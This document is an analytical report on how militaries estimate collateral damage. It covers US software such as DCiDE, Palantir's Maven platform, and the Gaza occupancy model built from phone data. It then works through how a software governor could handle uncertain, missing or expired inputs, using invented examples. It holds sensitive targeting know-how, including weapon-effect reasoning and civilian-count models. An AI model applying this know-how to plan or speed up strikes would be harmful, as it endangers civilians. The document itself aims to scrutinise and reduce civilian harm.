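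The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not specify how many days an estimate stays valid. Software could easily enforce a limit or recalculate the estimate just before the attack, but recalculation gives the same answer if the building, the weapon and the density table stay the same. The families had arrived, and the fighters had apparently gone, without changing any of those inputs. Only fresh observation of the building could have changed the estimate, and an observer might still have mistaken these families for the ones in the original intelligence.

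## How much of the estimating is already done by software?

Software already does much of the measuring and arithmetic in American collateral damage estimates, while analysts supply most of the facts it uses. Newer targeting platforms also search for civilians near a target. Israeli insiders told journalists that a program used in Gaza estimated how many civilians were in a house without anyone checking the house.

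### The American tools

In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised two programs, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. They did not explain what either one calculated, though the first, as its name suggests, was for coordinating attacks. The armed services had to provide a standard tool, and the technical group that produces the radius tables had to approve it.

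Ten years later, an Air Force document quoted by Defense Daily stated that "the joint community has mandated use" of a newer program, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool (DCiDE), for estimates on explosive and other kinetic weapons. DCiDE now works alongside two other programs, which the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) describes in *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report on the year to September 2025. The last column of this table is inferred from the steps of the methodology, because the report does not list what analysts enter.

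| Program | What it calculates | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE) | Precise three-dimensional coordinates of the target, taken from imagery | The decision that this is the right building |
| JMEM Weaponeering System (JWS) | The aimpoint, delivery conditions and number of weapons needed for a given chance of destroying the target | The effect the commander wants and a description of the target |
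| DCiDE | The collateral damage estimate, and the distances at which friendly troops would be at risk | The weapon and fuze, and what the neighbouring buildings are, what they are made of and who uses them |

An analyst can use DIEE to measure the target's position, run the other two programs, draw the graphic that the commander will see and send it to a database. The tools have about 18,000 user accounts, including some held by coalition partners, and in that year they supported more than 500 strike packages. The technical group has also updated DCiDE to follow edition E of the instruction.

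Central Command told Defense Daily in about January 2021 that the methodology is a deliberate process that trained analysts carry out, not "an algorithm or computer program." It added that programs such as DCiDE need "direct input" from those analysts, but did not say which inputs.

Software suits the lookups and multiplication in the process. If the analyst enters the right warhead and fuze, a program will not read the radius from the wrong row, and it can quickly test another aimpoint. But the entries that can change a casualty estimate most are still judgments. If an analyst mistakes a school for a house, the estimate will use the wrong population density even if the arithmetic is correct.

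The Pentagon has not released any information on whether DCiDE reduces civilian casualties. When Defense Daily asked Larry Lewis, the researcher who called for calibration of the estimates, he said, "we don't really have an answer."

### What analysts learn about the software

To qualify, analysts learn the method largely by hand. According to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), students work through the five levels with the radius tables and a casualty worksheet. They get 90 minutes for the practical exam if they use an electronic version and 105 if they use a calculator. They must score at least 80 percent on both this exam and a written one.

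The lesson on automation lasts an hour, comes after both exams and is not tested. The school explains that the training centres have different software. Because analysts first learn to do the calculation themselves, they can see where a program's number comes from. But they can qualify without showing that they can spot a bad input on the screen. The commands certify analysts separately and may test this skill.

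### Inaccurate plots

A program measures distance to whatever shape is in its database, which is why the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned about inaccurate plots. In 2015 they also asked commands to encourage organisations that report protected places to say how long the occupants are likely to stay.

Suppose a hospital is in the database only as a point at its main entrance, 140 metres from the aimpoint, but its nearest ward is 60 metres from the aimpoint. With a hypothetical hazard radius of 90 metres, the program finds nothing in the hazard area and returns Low. An analyst would probably notice the ward in the image, but would miss it by looking only at the result.

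The expected length of stay matters for places with a temporary use, such as a school that serves as a shelter for two months. Without an end date, the shelter entry could stay in the database for years, and analysts who find many outdated entries may begin to ignore the current ones.

### Better weapon data

Improvements in the underlying physics also spread through the tools. The technical group has begun measuring debris thrown by blasts, a gap in the 2015 methodology, in a multi-year test programme. In 2025 it detonated weapons in the ground and beneath a two-storey building, then studied the debris and its effects on people and nearby structures. DOT&E reports that the group uses the data to improve and validate the methods in DCiDE and JWS.

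Once the group changes a method in the software, every analyst who installs the update can use it. An error in the data reaches them the same way. These tests may make the estimates of weapon effects more accurate, but they do not show how many people are in a building.

The group also runs a database of past strikes, the Joint Battle Damage Assessment Repository. It collects mission reports, weapon data and video from the commands for the Middle East and Africa, and its developers are working on ways to extract strike details from operational chat logs. DOT&E lists its purposes as checking the weapon tools, training, and analysing how many weapons the forces use, but does not list counting civilian casualties. If staff added the findings of civilian harm investigations, researchers would have much of what they need to calibrate the estimates.

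### What Maven and similar platforms do

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, built by the software company Palantir as part of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to analyse drone video automatically. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, explains how it works. Maven puts data from many sources on one map, and Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. The user selects one, compares the aircraft or other weapons available by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen.

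Collateral damage estimation is not among the six baseline capabilities in the Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. The list is not exhaustive, and Maven can also take in results from other companies' software. Maven may therefore have the function or get estimates from DCiDE, but the public descriptions don't show whether it does.

Palantir has been more open about a separate feature, the "Collateral Concern Check". Its engineers demonstrated it at an exhibition in Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The program searches for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places within a chosen distance of the proposed target. It always searches the no-strike list, and the user can add other sources.

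Palantir's check resembles the part of Level 1 in which the analyst looks for collateral objects inside the hazard area, but its user chooses the distance, the data and the number of checks. If a command set the distance to the official effects radius, the check would be about as conservative as the methodology. With a shorter distance, it could miss a school inside the official radius. As the engineers describe it, the check finds places that may hold civilians and does not estimate casualties.

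A related Palantir application, Target Workbench, can use AI to look for civilians in video, photographs, social media posts and reports from aid workers. The engineers say it can help users notice passers-by, whom the methodology leaves out. Users accept or reject each detection, and only accepted ones go into later checks. Palantir's product document *Target Workbench* also describes warnings about how quickly intelligence loses its value.

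Palantir also makes larger claims. Janes, a defence publisher, understood from company representatives that Palantir's platform can connect a sensor to a weapon once a person has approved the target (Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

These vendor descriptions and demonstrations show that the functions exist in some form, but not how often the software misses a person or mistakes a farmer for a fighter. Aerial video also can't show people under a roof, so no detector that relied on it could have counted the people inside the Mosul house.

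Researchers outside the company describe such tools only in general terms. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, mentions collateral damage tools based on machine learning that combine data on urban density and critical infrastructure. A 2025 paper from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies cites legal researchers who say that militaries often use AI to help estimate collateral damage. These statements suggest that the tools exist but are weaker evidence that they work.

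### The war with Iran

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), citing CSIS, reports that they were attacking 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month.

Much less is public about how Maven helped to predict civilian harm. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. *AI in Iran* (2026), by the defence consultancy Forecast International, lists "strike damage assessments (estimated blast radius, etc.)" among Maven's uses, but the phrase could refer to predictions before a strike or assessments of damage afterwards. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders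 can use Maven, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, to list targets, rank them by strategic importance and review damage reports after a strike. These functions concern choosing targets and reviewing the results of strikes, not predicting civilian harm.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, acknowledged at a conference that speeding up AI in this way carries risks. Breaking Defense notes that he did not explicitly discuss collateral damage in Iran.

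The strike on the school in Minab is a possible case for software that compares images over time. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian article relaying American press reports, describes public satellite images showing that the building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. In 2022, CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* had proposed software that would compare the imagery behind an estimate with newer imagery taken for the attack and point out the differences. Such software would have flagged the change at Minab only if the older images dated from before the separation. If analysts had used recent images and misread them, the two sets would have matched.

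### Strikes that used early versions of Maven

Records of earlier campaigns might show whether AI has reduced civilian harm, but outsiders can't tell which strikes used it. Airwars examined the first years of Maven in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports an increase in civilian harm and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it. The number of Maven-supported strikes is classified, and more strikes or looser rules could also explain the increase. The study is therefore a reason to doubt claims that Maven protects civilians, but weak evidence that Maven caused the increase.

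Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack that killed two men and badly injured a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. Detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it, and the same detection can lead one operator to warn of civilians and another to propose a target.

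The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an investigation with Airwars, suggests that a man called Abdul-Rahman is the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted strike. Central Command replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped to select the target, and that it had found no errors in the collateral damage estimate.

If the military cannot identify the strikes that used AI, it can't compare their results with those of other strikes.

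### The occupancy model in Gaza

The best-known case of software producing the casualty estimate itself comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The main account is by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call in April 2024. The officers spoke anonymously, and the public has to rely on their testimony for how the software worked.

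In earlier wars, they said, intelligence staff spent a lot of time establishing how many people were in a house before an attack. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the military largely replaced this work with a calculation. The program started with the number of people who had lived in the house before the war, based on the size of the building and a list of residents. It then reduced that number by the share of residents who had supposedly left the neighbourhood:

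expected occupants = pre-war residents × share of the neighbourhood's people still there

The Israeli military had a system that tracked mobile phones in Gaza to estimate how many people had fled from the north. If the phone data indicated that half a neighbourhood had left, a house with 10 residents was counted as holding five people. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that the model for estimating civilian harm relied mainly on phone use across a wider neighbourhood, whereas in earlier campaigns the military had watched the particular building.

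This method resembles a simplified Level 5. Both use a building's normal occupancy instead of counting the people inside. The Israeli formula also adjusts for residents who have fled, which the American density table does not do by itself. Its weakness is that it assumes every house in a neighbourhood empties at the same rate.

People who stay behind in a bombardment tend to gather in the houses that seem safest. In an invented neighbourhood of 100 houses with 10 residents each, half of the 1,000 people leave and the other 500 crowd into 20 houses, 25 in each. The program estimates five people in every house. Its total of 500 is right, but its estimate for every house is wrong, because 80 houses are empty and 20 hold five times as many people as predicted.

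If the military attacks when the target is at home, the errors do not cancel out. The house is occupied, so it is more likely to be one of the crowded 20 than one of the empty 80. The model would therefore systematically underestimate deaths, even with a perfect figure for how many people had left.

Phone data add another error, because a phone with a flat battery or no signal looks the same as one whose owner has left. If a power cut disconnected half of the remaining phones in this example, the estimate would fall from 5 people per house to 2.5, although nobody had moved. One of Abraham's sources said the program did produce fractional figures. The Joint Chiefs round their total up, which at least removes the appearance of such precision.

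The same source said that the model "was not connected to reality" and described a strike on a house where, unknown to the military, several families were hiding. The source said the army knew such errors could happen and used the model because it was faster.

The estimates were then compared with limits that were high by the standards of recent American campaigns. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 to kill a senior commander. The New York Times reported that an order on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a Washington Post investigation, says the limit rose from one civilian to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. The accounts agree that the limits rose sharply but differ on the rank to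 which each number applied.

High limits make an inaccurate model more dangerous. In the invented neighbourhood, a limit of 20 would let an officer approve an attack on a house of 25 people, because the program reports only five. With a limit of zero, the same estimate would rule out the attack.

The Israeli military told Abraham and his partners that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained that its forces had followed the law. It has also said that human analysts make the final decision on targets. These replies concern who decides and under which rules, but a person can assess each target individually and still rely on the program for the number of occupants.

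Israeli military data indicated that 83 percent of the Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, which links the toll to the use of AI. That figure cannot show how far off the model was, because it also reflects the limits the military chose, the size of the bombs and mistakes about who was a fighter. A test of the model would have to compare the predicted and actual number of people in each house.

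### More estimates, less time for each

Software shortens the work on each target, and commanders can use the saved time for checking or for attacking more targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It did so with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS.

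As a rough calculation, 20 people who each work 12 hours a day and together handle 400 targets a day have 36 minutes of one person's time for each target. With 2,000 people, it would be 60 hours. This combines staffing figures from an exercise with the pace of the war in Iran, where many more than 20 people must have worked on the targets, so it illustrates the scale of the change and not the actual staffing. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but the evidence it gives is about speed and staff numbers.

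Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries are deploying such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian casualties, sees a tension between generating targets quickly and thoroughly assessing who is near them. She also thinks AI could help protect civilians, for instance by modelling more accurately how weapons affect local building materials.

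David Deptula, the retired general who thought a casualty cutoff of zero was too strict, likes the new tools but does not expect to use them in a war with China. He expects such a war to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, with few civilians near the most important ones. An unnamed Pentagon official told the same magazine that relying on speed makes the risk to civilians much higher. If both are right, commanders would find software for detecting civilians least useful in the kind of war where automated targeting moves fastest.

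### One number on the screen

A casualty estimate of five looks the same on a screen whether it comes from a head count an hour ago, a density table or a phone count for a whole district. An analyst who fills in the worksheet by hand has to write down each input, and so can see when the population figure came from a table. When a program fills it in, the user has to open the calculation to find out, and has little time to do so at a pace of hundreds of targets a day.

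A program could show commanders the assumptions by listing the source and date of every input next to the result. It could also show a range, as Oak Ridge's newer population maps do. Users may or may not read these details under pressure.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily, and of decision-makers who substitute probabilities for legal judgment. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2026) traces the military's reliance on numbers from the Vietnam War to AI and argues that this reliance can displace judgment and make civilian harm seem normal. Both make legal and historical arguments, and neither measures how often operators accept a wrong estimate.

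Testimony from Gaza is similar, though it concerns the choice of targets. Abraham's sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on a person an AI system had marked as a fighter, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. These operators had a great many targets and permission to trust the machine, so their accounts do not show that people would do the same under stricter orders.

In a controlled experiment published in 2024, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found a more mixed pattern. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an adviser described as either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public,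 and the researchers could tell them the correct answer. Analysts know far more about their work, but they seldom learn how many people were in the building, so years of using the program may not teach them when to distrust its number.

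## What would a governor need beyond the methodology's output?

To use a collateral damage estimate safely, a governor would need to know how old each input is, where it came from and how likely it is to be wrong. Analysts know much of this when they finish an estimate, but the result they pass on includes very little of it.

### The final call as a data record

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the result as one line of fields, the final call. In the Level 5 example, a school near the target was full by day and normally empty at night. The call for that target would contain roughly these entries:

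| Field | Entry | What a governor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 5 | Whether a casualty limit applies |
| Risk | Low | Whether a higher authority has to approve |
| Weapon class | Guided | The type of weapon on board |
| Weapon restriction | The warhead and fuze from the analysis | The warhead and the fuze setting |
| Heading recommendation | None | The direction of attack, when there is one |
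| Casualty estimate | 91 by day, 1 by night | The number for the current period |
| Restriction statement | Night attack only | The time |

Software could enforce these conditions well. If a crew tried to attack at noon, the governor would block a strike with an estimate of 91. It would also need the command's definition of night, which the call does not include.

The call has no field for the date of the estimate, the age of the imagery or the source of the densities. The Joint Chiefs want analysts to report much of this elsewhere. Assumptions about neighbouring buildings go into the electronic target folder. Analysts mark any pattern-of-life data on the graphic and repeat it in a database remark. They may also tell the commander about the uncertainties in a spoken briefing, which software cannot check.

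DCiDE, the program that now calculates the estimates, may store many of these inputs. A governor could use them only if its designers connected it to DCiDE's files.

A governor would also need to handle blank fields correctly. A target rated Low at Levels 1 to 4 has no casualty estimate. If the governor read the blank as zero, it would treat a strike with a small accepted risk as one that harms nobody.

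A fuller record would attach a source, a date and an end condition to every input. For the school, with invented dates, part of it might look like this:

| Input | Value | Source | Date | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 6,000 sq ft | Satellite image | 1 March | The building changes |
| Use | School | No-strike list | Two years ago | Somebody reports a new use |
| Normal density at night | 0 | Regional density table | Last year | Normal life stops |
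| People seen after dark | Unknown | Nobody has looked | None | Somebody looks |

Much of this can be collected automatically, because image files usually contain a date and the software can record which density table it used. The Joint Chiefs already ask anyone who nominates a no-strike site for the date, the accuracy of the coordinates and, if known, the number of people there and their working hours. The last row is harder to fill in because somebody has to watch the school.

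### Zero and unknown

The density table lists zero for schools at night because they are normally empty then. On a worksheet, the same zero could mean that somebody watched the school being assessed and saw nobody, or that nobody entered a figure.

Software can easily treat missing data as zero. A spreadsheet counts an empty cell as zero in a multiplication, so a missing population density gives the same result as a density of zero. Many databases have a separate value for missing data, but they usually skip it when they add up a column, which has the same effect on the total.

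Governor designs need this distinction as well. In their newer version of the convoy scenario, Arkin and colleagues describe the apartment building as "potentially heavily populated". A yes-or-no entry for "populated" cannot record that uncertainty, so the software needs a third value, "unknown", and a rule for handling it.

The Joint Chiefs have such a rule for tents. If nobody can establish who uses a tent, the analyst gives it the density of a poor village house. If that density is 4 at night, as for the family house in the example, applying the same rule to the school would add 3 × 4 × 1.0 = 12 casualties and bring the night total to 12.75, which rounds up to 13. That exceeds the example's cutoff of 5, so the decision would go to a higher authority.

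Extending the tent rule to every building would require a lot of surveillance. Most shops, offices and workshops in a town are empty at night, but each one near a target would count as a home until somebody had watched it.

### When an estimate expires

Estimates go out of date as their inputs age, and the inputs age at different rates. A record could give each input its own time limit, and the whole estimate would expire when its first input does. For example, if a command accepts imagery for 90 days, an image taken on 1 March is good until 30 May. But if the estimate also relies on a head count from a drone that stops watching at 23:30 on 20 May, the estimate expires then.

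The designers then have to decide which number replaces the head count when the drone leaves. Suppose the drone has counted 60 people in the school, so the night total is 61 and the target is High. If the program went back to the density table, the total would drop to 1 and the target would become Low, although nobody had seen the families leave. An analyst would remember them, but the software needs an explicit rule. A safer rule would count people as present until somebody sees them leave, and let a sighting of an empty building expire after a few hours.

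The right number of hours is hard to know. Oak Ridge's density project has a similar problem, with no formula for weighing a two-year-old observation against one from two weeks ago, and specialists judge when data are too old.

### The school with a 10 percent chance of families

Zając writes that collateral damage estimation usually gives "a more or less broad estimate" of how many people an attack will kill. The final call gives only one number for each period.

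Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that displaced families are sleeping in the school. The night total is 0.75 if the school is empty and 60.75 if the families are there. The mean is:

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 60.75 = 6.75

The worksheet still gives 1, because it uses the normal density. The worse outcome is 61. A governor could compare any of these three numbers with the cutoff of 5:

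- **Point estimate.** The governor compares the worksheet's 1 with the cutoff and allows the attack.
- **Mean.** It compares 6.75 with the cutoff and blocks the attack. In this example, it blocks whenever the chance of families is above about 7 percent, because 0.75 + 60 × 0.07 is just under 5.
- **Worst plausible case.** It uses the highest outcome that has at least a 1 percent chance, which is 61, and blocks the attack. The 1 percent is an arbitrary choice that somebody has to make.

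The harm becomes clear over many attacks. Suppose there are 300 targets, each beside a school like this one. The chance that families are inside is 10 percent at 100 of the schools and 5 percent at another 100. Someone has just confirmed that the other 100 are empty. On average, families are in 15 of the 300 schools.

| Rule | Attacks allowed | Attacks blocked | Blocked although the school was empty | Expected casualties |
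|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1,125 |
| Mean | 200 | 100 | 90 | 450 |
| Worst plausible case | 100 | 200 | 185 | 75 |

These casualties include the injured, so the table does not give the number of deaths.

The mean rule blocks 100 more attacks than the point estimate and avoids 675 casualties. The worst-case rule blocks another 100 and avoids 375 more casualties, or 3.75 per blocked attack. A commander who accepts up to 5 casualties for such a target might object to losing the second 100 attacks, but on average five of them would hit a school full of families and cause about 61 casualties each. The choice depends on whether the cutoff is meant to limit the average harm or the harm from any single strike. The proportionality rule covers harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", which does not settle how to treat a small chance of a large loss.

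Blocking an attack can also lead to deaths. If each target left alone caused four civilian casualties elsewhere, the worst-case rule's extra 100 refusals would cause 400 casualties and avoid 375. The mean rule would still do better than the point estimate, causing 400 and avoiding 675. No collateral damage estimate includes the casualties a target would cause if left alone, because they depend on what the target would do next.

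Since a permission needs stronger evidence than a veto, a governor could combine the rules by permitting an attack if the worst plausible case is within the limit, vetoing it if the mean is above the limit, and referring everything else to a person. In this example, each of the three outcomes would apply to 100 targets.

The United States has used a standard close to the worst-case rule. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of drone strikes in Pakistan, examines the Obama administration's requirement of "near certainty" that a strike would not harm civilians. After the change from the looser standard of "reasonable certainty", the study's measure of strike precision averaged 95 percent. Other scholars have argued that civilian casualties fell mainly because there were fewer strikes. A governor with a strict rule could reduce casualties in the same way, by blocking more attacks. Nobody can tell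 from casualty data what the blocked attacks would have achieved.

"Near certainty" would also need a number before software could apply it. At a threshold of 95 percent, a governor would allow an attack with a 5 percent chance that families are present, and at 99 percent it would block the same attack.

### Where the probability could come from

The 10 percent chance in the example is invented, and the mean rule is sensitive to it. The governor allows the attack at 7 percent and blocks it at 8 percent, a difference few analysts could defend.

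Oak Ridge's density project is the closest published work. *A Bayesian Machine Learning Model for Estimating Building Occupancy* describes a system that keeps the uncertainty from its data, expert judgments and model settings in the final estimate. By 2022 it held more than 50,000 observations, many vague. In the earlier museum example, the visit length and floor area were exact. If visits instead last two to three hours, and a satellite image shows only that a building with a 50,000-square-foot footprint has one to three floors, the density could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6 people per 1,000 square feet. The system represents this uncertainty as probability distributions.

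That range covers normal use. For schools, the project works from enrolment, attendance, staff numbers and shifts, so its range for a school at night stays close to zero even if 60 people are asleep in the classrooms. The governor needs a separate estimate of the chance that the building has become a shelter. The project does estimate densities for settlements of displaced people, using a housing formula and figures from humanitarian organisations. Analysts could use a similar figure for the school, but only once somebody had found families living there. If aid workers reported that 30 of a district's 300 schools were shelters, 10 percent would be a reasonable starting point for a school that nobody had checked. Schools close to the fighting might be much more or much less likely to hold families.

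Machine-learning researchers have also tried to use open data on the United States to predict what buildings are used for. Some use Bayesian neural networks, which estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The main difficulty is that houses vastly outnumber other buildings. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 buildings are houses, 45 are commercial and 5 are schools. A model that labels every building a house is 95 percent accurate and misses all five schools. Anyone who used such a model in a governor would need to know how often it misses schools and hospitals, and to test it in the country where the war is, because an American house may look nothing like one in Mosul.

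Published estimates of harm can be even less suitable. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a test of how language models make military decisions, gives each type of civilian target a fixed casualty value. The researchers searched a database of armed conflict for 2015 to 2024, chose the three deadliest events for each type, and averaged the deaths. The values are 86 for a school, 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential city area. The hospital figure comes from events with 60, 100 and 471 deaths, so one event accounts for most of it.

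These values are deliberately upper bounds, which is reasonable for comparing different models' choices. They do not depend on the bomb, the time of day or the number of people inside. A governor that used 86 for every strike affecting a school would block nearly all of them, even when somebody had just checked the school. The values also have no probabilities attached, so nobody could calculate a mean from them.

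### Sensing at release

A camera on the drone or the weapon could update the estimate in the last minutes before a strike. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of moral responsibility in teams of humans and AI, summarises CNA's analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. CNA sorted the incidents into twelve pathways, grouped under misidentification and collateral damage. Its proposed uses of AI include alerts when transient civilians appear.

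Such alerts work for people who arrive late and stay in the open, but the camera has to cover more than the hazard area. If a weapon takes 30 seconds to land and nobody can divert it, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 metres in that time. For a hazard radius of 60 metres, the software would have to search out to 105 metres, about three times the area. A car at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres, so the search would have to reach 510 metres, or 72 times the area. Software could check this way that no pedestrian will reach a courtyard before impact, but could rarely do the same for cars on a town's roads. The problem is much easier if the crew can steer the weapon away until shortly before impact.

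Alerts also stop attacks that would have harmed no civilians. Suppose civilians arrive late in 20 of 1,000 attacks, and the software detects 90 percent of those arrivals but gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the other attacks. The software would stop 18 attacks correctly and 49 needlessly.

People who are already indoors are much harder to detect. Suppose a drone that watches the school all evening would notice families there 80 percent of the time, and never raises a false alarm. If it sees nobody, the chance that they are inside falls from 10 percent to:

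(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2 percent

The mean falls to about 2, so the mean rule now allows the attack. The worst-case rule still blocks it, because 2.2 percent is above its 1 percent threshold. If the camera instead watches for only the last minute, when the families are asleep, it might notice them 5 percent of the time. Seeing nobody lowers the chance only to about 9.5 percent and the mean to about 6.5, so both rules still block the attack. A governor would need to record how long somebody watched and at what hours, because "no civilians seen" means little without those details.

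Watching a house for longer does not reveal people who never come outside, like the families in the Mosul house. A program that treated each of the three days of watching there as independent evidence would have calculated a higher probability each day that no civilians were inside, even though the families were there.

Live cameras reveal little about stored explosives, because a building looks the same from above whether it holds ten kilograms or ten tonnes. For a target like the one in Hawija, a record could carry forward the entry "explosives present, amount unknown", and designers could add a secondary explosion as a possible outcome with its own probability and casualty figure. Analysts would have to get both numbers from intelligence about the building's contents.
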